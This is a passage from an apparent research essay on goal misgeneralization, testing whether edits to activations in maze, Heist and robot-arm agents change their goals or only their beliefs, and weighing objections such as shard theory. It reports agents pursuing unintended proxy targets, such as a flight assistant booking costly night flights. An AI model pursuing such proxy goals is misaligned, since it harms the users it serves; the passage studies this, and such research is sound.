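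Such a crude edit may work because the network uses negative values to mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rises from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 as the agent collects the objects. Raising every activation therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. If so, the edit gives the agent a false belief about its progress without changing what it values.

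If this explanation is right, larger increases should also send the agent to the red key and then to the gem. In this layer, however, the agent went for the red key when the experimenter lowered the activations, and the best shift sent it to the gem in only 3% of trials. The experimenter cannot fully explain the red key result. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 made the agent take the red key first in 75% of trials, and a shift in the first layer sent it to the gem in 50%. There was no good way to predict which shift would lead to which object.

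The experimenter tested the role of the negative values more directly by setting the activations for three of the four corridors to zero. The agent went to the remaining corridor every time. The edit may have removed the agent's tendency to seek the three objects, or its tendency to go to the three places.

The experimenter then shuffled the objects among the corridors to test whether zeroing a corridor had deleted its object as a target. If zeroing the left corridor had deleted the blue key, for example, the agent should be willing to go left when the green key was there instead, and it should ignore the blue key in its new location. But the agent avoided a zeroed corridor whatever object it contained. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this effect in every trial.

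The edit therefore suppresses a location, and its effect does not follow the blue key when the key moves. As long as the key stays where it is, the result is indistinguishable from deleting a goal. Activations near an object normally rise to about zero once the agent has collected it, so the edit may make the agent act as if nothing were left to collect in the corridor.

A feature for the blue key would be hard to find and delete. The maze agent had channels for its cheese, but the Heist network uses the same channels for all four objects and distinguishes them by how strongly the channels respond. Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects either. Linear classifiers could identify the next object in the sequence from one layer with 99.3% accuracy, but that object can be inferred from which keys are left. The classifiers may therefore be detecting the network's representation of the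 remaining keys rather than a separately stored goal.

The experimenter warns that the uniform shifts push activations outside their normal range, as do most of the other edits, which attracted the agent to a place by changing a single spot in one channel. Such edits may exploit connections that the network does not use when its activations are not edited. Zeroing a corridor is stronger evidence, because zero is a normal value. Most of the results come from a single network at one point in its training.

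### Robots that receive an instruction

The agents described so far learned one task, so their target could be anywhere in the weights. A robot that can perform many tasks needs a signal that specifies which one to do now. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for this signal in five models that control robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. Three of the models have one part that processes images and language and another that generates movements.

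The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, in scenes where the robot could do several tasks. They then added a steering vector at one layer. This vector was the difference between the activations under the true instruction and under the filler. The table gives the number of episodes in which the robot completed the chosen task.

| Model | Filler only | Filler and steering vector | Filler and random vector | Filler and another task's vector | True instruction |
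|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 46 of 50 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The π0.5 results come from adding the same vector at every position of the instruction in layer 2. At layer 5, this method restored the task in 74 episodes, and a version built from only 32 sparse-autoencoder features restored it in 64. The other models in the table received a different vector at each position. A single averaged vector had no effect on SmolVLA.

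In four of the five models, then, researchers can separate the signal for the choice of task from the view of the scene. The cameras show the same objects with or without the vector, but the vector determines whether the robot does the chosen task. This is closer to rewriting a target than anything in the Sokoban or Heist experiments.

But the vector comes from runs in which the model had read the true instruction in the same scene, so it may only restore the words that the filler removed. An instruction is a cue that selects a task, and restoring a cue does not necessarily change what a robot pursues. Grant and colleagues note that they did not test the vector against a competing instruction. In a stronger test, researchers would tell the robot to do one task, add the vector for another, and then move the objects to see whether the robot still completed the second task.

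Some evidence suggests that the instruction works as a label for a practised routine. When researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. A model can also identify the task from the scene alone. With an empty instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96% in a set of tasks with different objects, but from 98% to 12% when several goals shared one scene.

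The task may be easiest to read in layers where an edit cannot change it. In π0.5's vision-language part, classifiers distinguished four tasks best at layer 13, with 76.4% accuracy, but the researchers' first attempts to restore the task by editing layers 9 and 13 failed. In the part that generates movements, they found the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished the tasks and overwrote them with values from another task. The robot still completed its original task every time in three of the five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth. Deleting the most readable "goal feature" might have had as little effect.

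Overwriting all the activations in the last two layers of the movement part had a much larger effect. When the new activations came from a recording of another task, π0.5 followed the recorded movements in 99.6% of the cases where the comparison was clear. A real robot arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials and either closed on nothing or picked up whatever block was there.

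The edit gave the robot a new movement rather than a new goal. With a new goal, it would have reached for the object in its new position, as the unedited robot did. Grant and colleagues conclude that the movement part holds programs tied to fixed coordinates. But the edit itself may explain much of the result, because it replaces the activations just before the output at every step, leaving very little computation that could adjust for the moved object.

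### A language model's map and plans

Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent that picked up useless keys on its way to a goal square. This agent also receives its task in words. They decoded its map of the grid and also tried to read its plans.

The small network that decoded the map labelled each square as agent, goal, wall or open floor, with about 70% to 75% accuracy. It identified 83% to 99% of goal squares, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best guess at the goal's location was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even on the largest grids. The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time.

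A linear classifier reached only 39.1%, compared with 75.7% for the small network, so the model does not seem to store most of the map along simple directions. A linear edit such as LEACE might therefore fail to remove the goal's location.

The plans were harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues trained another network to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations recorded after the agent's written reasoning, and 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before it. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but much less than a complete route.

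Over the same period, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%. The model seems to shift from representing the grid to representing its next move. Editing the goal's location after the reasoning might therefore be too late, because the model may already have chosen a move.

Arghal and colleagues also tried resampling from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had read the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they overwrote all the layers at once, either at the positions that describe the grid or just before the answer. They leave open whether the model uses the map they decoded. Even a successful edit to that map might change only the model's belief about where the goal square is.

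## Objections to the distinction between cue and target

### A policy as a classifier of moves

Some critics argue that a classifier and the maze network are the same kind of thing, since one turns a picture into a label and the other turns a picture into one of five moves. A trained policy is a fixed function from inputs to outputs, and they claim that when such a function goes wrong on new inputs, the features it responds to completely explain the error. On this view, the mouse that runs to the corner relies on a spurious cue, and "it pursues the corner" is only an observer's summary of many wrong outputs.

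Shah and colleagues agree that one framework can cover both cases, and they describe a function that maps pictures or game states to labels or actions. But they draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because they count spurious cues as misgeneralized goals. One of their examples is a network trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It called any animal in snow a wolf and any other animal a husky, so they describe its goal as detecting snow. Another network, built to recognise skin cancer, was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph also showed a ruler.

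If goals are defined by behaviour alone, goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system. But this definition doesn't indicate where to edit the system, and it doesn't account for the wolf classifier's inability to bring about snow.

Another of their examples shows that a fixed function can have a target. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice. It reads a list of flights, gives each one the score

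a × cost + b × stops + c × night,

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and picks the highest. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learned 1, −5 and 2 from two of her past choices. Both times she took a non-stop night flight because every alternative had a stop, so the wrong weights explain her choices as well as the right ones.

Now suppose a non-stop day flight costs 4 and a non-stop night flight costs 9. Alice would score them −4 and −12 and take the day flight. The assistant scores them 4 and 11 and books the night flight. It uses its weights to rank the results of its choice, so it has a target in a literal sense. Setting the two faulty weights to 0 would remove its preference for expensive night flights, but both flights would then score 0, so it still would not prefer the cheap one.

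Most trained networks have no such list of weights, so the evidence must come from behaviour. An agent, unlike a classifier, can reach the same outcome from different starting points and by different routes. The Sokoban agent found another route in all five levels where researchers blocked the one it had planned, and the language model fetched a key when a locked door blocked its path. The maze mouse stepped left when the path to the corner began that way, although this was only one maze. The CoinRun experiments did not include a comparable level, where the only way to the end starts with a detour to the left.

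Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept pursuing an outcome along routes that another character chose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training a partner that knew the order often led the way. The researchers then swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included its penalties. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. The agent's path in the first test is what we would expect if it had learned to follow the partner rather than memorised a route.

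A critic can reply that a large enough classifier of moves would pass all these tests if it had learned the right first step for every kind of obstruction. It would, but such a network might still have a goal. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a standard, used by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others, by which a system counts as having beliefs and desires if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. The standard is meant to exclude thermometers. If we assume the mouse is heading for the corner, we can predict much of what it will do in untried mazes without running the network, which we could not do if we knew only that the network maps pixels to moves.

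The philosopher David Chalmers takes a similar view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that a purely algorithmic explanation could in principle predict everything a system does, often more accurately than an explanation in terms of the system's reasons. But he argues that it would leave out those reasons and might miss generalizations, and he sees no conflict in using both kinds of explanation.

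The critics are still right that behaviour can justify describing an agent as pursuing the corner even if no part of its network stores the corner as a goal. In that case, there may be no single feature whose ablation would remove the goal.

### Not seeing the cheese and not wanting it

An agent's choices depend on what it wants and what it believes about the world. Researchers find features by looking for activity that varies with something in the world, such as the position of the cheese. Such activity looks like a belief. If it is one, ablating it changes what the agent believes but not its target, even if the agent then takes a very different path.

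In the original post about the maze mouse, the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked in response why the channel was not simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief rather than its motivation.

A member of the team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to some area of the maze, which moves with the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 is part of that computation, so changing it changes part of the motivation. The reply added that any motivation has to consist of operations that are not themselves motivations, and that people will find this strange at first. The team's more specific reason was that the channels that track the cheese seem to start slightly different computations, each of which makes the mouse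 more likely to seek cheese under somewhat different conditions.

The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, no false belief will reliably make it put the red balls in the blue basket. The reader would use the word "values" for the parts that would allow such control. The team agreed that editing beliefs would not scale to capable agents and said they were more interested in how training builds motivations.

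The team's definition of motivation is workable but too broad. If motivation includes everything from detecting the cheese to moving towards it, then covering the mouse's eyes changes its motivation. This makes the definition useless for determining whether an ablation altered the target.

#### A second use for the same information

Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat has something like a belief (it is 60 degrees) and a goal (70 degrees). Suppose it turns on the heating whenever the temperature it senses is below its setting. If somebody makes the sensor read 15 degrees too high, the heating comes on when

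temperature + 15 < 70,

which means below 55 degrees. Leaving the sensor alone and lowering the setting to 55 has exactly the same effect. The heating then behaves identically in every room, so watching it can never reveal which change somebody made. But if the thermostat also has a display, then in a room at 60 degrees the display will show 75 after the first change and 60 after the second.

The maze needs a similar test, in which the mouse has a second use for the cheese's location. The imaginary mouse values the corner at 10, the cheese at 6 and each step at −1, and it stops when it reaches the corner or the cheese. In an ordinary maze with the corner 8 steps away and the cheese 2 steps away on another branch, it goes to the cheese. It goes to the corner instead both when it cannot see the cheese and when the cheese has become worthless to it.

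In a version of the maze with a loop, one route reaches the corner in 5 steps and another in 7, and the cheese is 2 steps along the shorter route. A mouse that sees the cheese but does not want it expects −2 from the short route, because the cheese would end its run, and 10 − 7 = 3 from the long one, so it takes the long route. A mouse that cannot see the cheese expects 10 − 5 = 5 from the short route, so it goes that way and runs into the cheese.

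| Mouse | Cheese and corner on different branches | Cheese in the way of the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Goes to the cheese | Takes the short route and gets the cheese |
| Does not see the cheese | Goes to the corner | Takes the short route and runs into the cheese |
| Does not want the cheese | Goes to the corner | Takes the long route |

Testing the real mouse would probably not give a clear answer, because its training mazes had no loops and it never had a reason to avoid cheese. Researchers would have to train an agent that needs the cheese's location for more than one purpose. Mini and colleagues compared the edited mouse with an unedited one in the same maze without cheese, but this comparison cannot separate the two explanations either, because a mouse that saw the cheese and didn't care about it could also behave as if the cheese were absent.

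#### Ambiguous training and ambiguous tests

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a closely related problem in training, which they call *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between its intended objective U and another objective Ũ if

optimal policies for U = optimal policies for Ũ

under every distribution of situations used in training. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are such a pair in CoinRun, at least if the character always gets the coin when it reaches the end.

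One impossibility result concerns training methods that may produce any agent that is optimal in training. If pursuing some goal Ũ is optimal in training but would lead to very poor results in new situations, judged by the intended goal U, such a method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in those situations. The result does not establish how likely this is, and it would not apply to a method that favoured agents with the intended goal.

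Their definition compares two goals, but an experimenter who has edited a network has a similar problem telling whether the edit changed the agent's goal or its beliefs. If every test maze has the cheese and the corner on different branches, testing the agent in a thousand more such mazes will not help. Similarly, training on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end did not teach the agent to look for the coin.

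Looking inside the network does not remove the difficulty. According to Chalmers, philosophical theories of what an internal state represents mostly rely on what the state correlates with and what the system uses it for. Channel 55 correlates with the cheese's position, which suggests a belief that the cheese is there, but a large value in it also draws the mouse to that place, which suggests a goal of going there. Chalmers notes that training a classifier to read a network's activations works for belief-like states, because researchers can check the classifier's answers against the world. They have no obvious way to do the same for goals without already knowing what the system's goals are.

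He also distinguishes currently active attitudes from standing ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the standing ones in the weights. A steering vector changes activations, so it might alter what the mouse currently takes to be true without changing a standing preference for the corner.

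Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of reading activations are too coarse even to distinguish belief from similar states such as acceptance, which means relying on a claim for practical purposes without believing it. Philosophers separate the two by changing the evidence and the practical stakes, since belief should follow the evidence while acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect access to a language model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish what it desires. The same seems true of the mouse, although internal access helps in choosing which behavioural tests to run.

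### When the agent misidentifies its target

One objection is that a single failure can be both a spurious cue and a proxy goal, so there is little point in distinguishing them. An agent can only pursue an object that it can recognise by its features. If it relies on the wrong feature, it may travel skilfully to the wrong object. This looks like a spurious cue because the agent identified the object by an unreliable feature, and like a proxy goal because it competently pursued something its designers did not intend.

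Langosco and colleagues produced a failure of this kind. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so no position could serve as a proxy. They then gave it mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It appeared to have learned to pursue yellow things instead of lines.

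In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek investigated why the agent seemed to prefer yellow. They noticed that shrinking the game's image for the network made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. The apparent preference may therefore have arisen partly because gems were easier to see. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes also cut training time from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

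Researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred it.

The explanation seems to lie in how the network receives colours. Its input has three colour channels, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this:

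| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line using only the green channel cannot see a red line on black, so it goes to the gem. When offered a green line and the gem, it sees both and can choose the line, the shape it was trained on. It would seem to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, although it looks for the same thing in both.

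Further tests on black backgrounds partly support this. Agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation. One agent liked the green line best, then the red line, then the gem, so it may have learned to detect shape after all. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one of those that stayed highly capable strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

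The study did not ablate a colour channel, but the effects would probably differ from agent to agent. If an agent finds its goal only through the green channel, zeroing that channel would make the yellow line invisible to it. The agent would then wander, and an agent moving at random needs 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained one. An agent that relies on the red channel might be barely affected, unless it uses green to see the walls or the mouse. Neither agent would acquire a new target.

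Ablation could still repair an agent that has learned both colour and shape. Suppose an agent's attraction to an object is

2 × yellow + 1 × line.

The gem scores 2 and the red line scores 1, so the agent goes to the gem. Without the yellow feature, the scores are 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the line, just as the bird classifier falls back on shape. An observer would say the edit had changed the agent's target from yellow things to lines. But an agent that had learned only yellow would score both objects 0 after the same edit. Since the random seed can decide which kind of agent training produces, researchers would have to test the edit on each network separately.

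The objection is therefore right about the gem, where one failure fits both descriptions, but the distinction may still be useful elsewhere. Better recognition of lines could fix the agent that goes to the gem, but better recognition of cheese would not help a mouse that heads for the corner whether or not it sees cheese. If this mouse recognises cheese by its position, as a critic might say, it should start looking elsewhere when it finds the corner empty. In the one trial in which Trim and Grayston placed the mouse there, it gave no clear sign of doing so.

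### Many pulls and no single target

Shard theory challenges the assumption that an agent has one target to change. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend, so they have more influence in similar situations. *Shard Theory* applies the idea to neural networks, where a *shard* is a computation that steers behaviour and becomes active in certain contexts.

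The argument against a single target is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and different computations are active in different situations. Training should therefore produce many tendencies, each tied to its own contexts, and they need not serve one overall goal. If so, it is a mistake to ask whether an ablation changed "the" target.

The maze mouse provides some support, since whether it would detour for cheese depended on where the cheese was. A member of the team also pointed out that "go to the top-right region" could not have been a fully successful goal in training, since the cheese moved around within that region. The training was therefore not ambiguous between the region and the cheese in Friedl and colleagues' sense, yet the mouse still learned to favour the corner. Their theorem concerns agents that are optimal in training, but real training can also produce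 tendencies that are useful without being optimal.

The theory implies that the same ablation will have different effects in different places. Suppose the corner pulls with a strength of 2 everywhere, while cheese pulls with a strength of 3 near the corner and 1 elsewhere. Deleting the corner's pull changes nothing near the corner, where the mouse goes to the cheese anyway, but sends it to the cheese everywhere else. Deleting the cheese's pull changes the mouse's path only near the corner. The average effect over many mazes would mostly reflect how many mazes of each kind the experimenter had included.

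The theory also makes it harder to separate belief from desire. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, move around looking for it, and model where it might be. If the baby's knowledge of the juice's location develops as part of its desire for juice, one edit may damage both.

Critics reply that an agent can have many influences and still be coherent. The imaginary mouse that values the corner at 10 and the cheese at 6 is pulled toward both, but a single ranking of outcomes settles every choice between them. Some also expect the pulls to merge as agents become more capable, either through compromise or because one comes to dominate. The podcast AXRP (2023) put the question to Pope as a choice between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

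Defenders can answer parts of this objection. A reply in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* argues that a strong shard for diamonds would survive such a compromise, because it would oppose any plan that produced no diamonds. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a common argument for expecting agents to become coherent, which is that mathematical theorems show that all incoherent agents waste resources. Neither answer shows that the pulls will stay separate. If they merge, deleting one pull from a small maze agent tells us little about a more capable agent, which might store its ranking in one place or spread it across the network.

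Other critics regard shard theory as a vocabulary that has not yet produced any findings. One objects that there is a gap between its simplest shards, such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", and the rational agents that shards supposedly develop into. The gap matters for ablation because the simple rule depends entirely on its cue, so deleting the feature that detects diamonds would disable it. A shard that uses planning to reach diamonds could still work after the same deletion if it had another way to find them.
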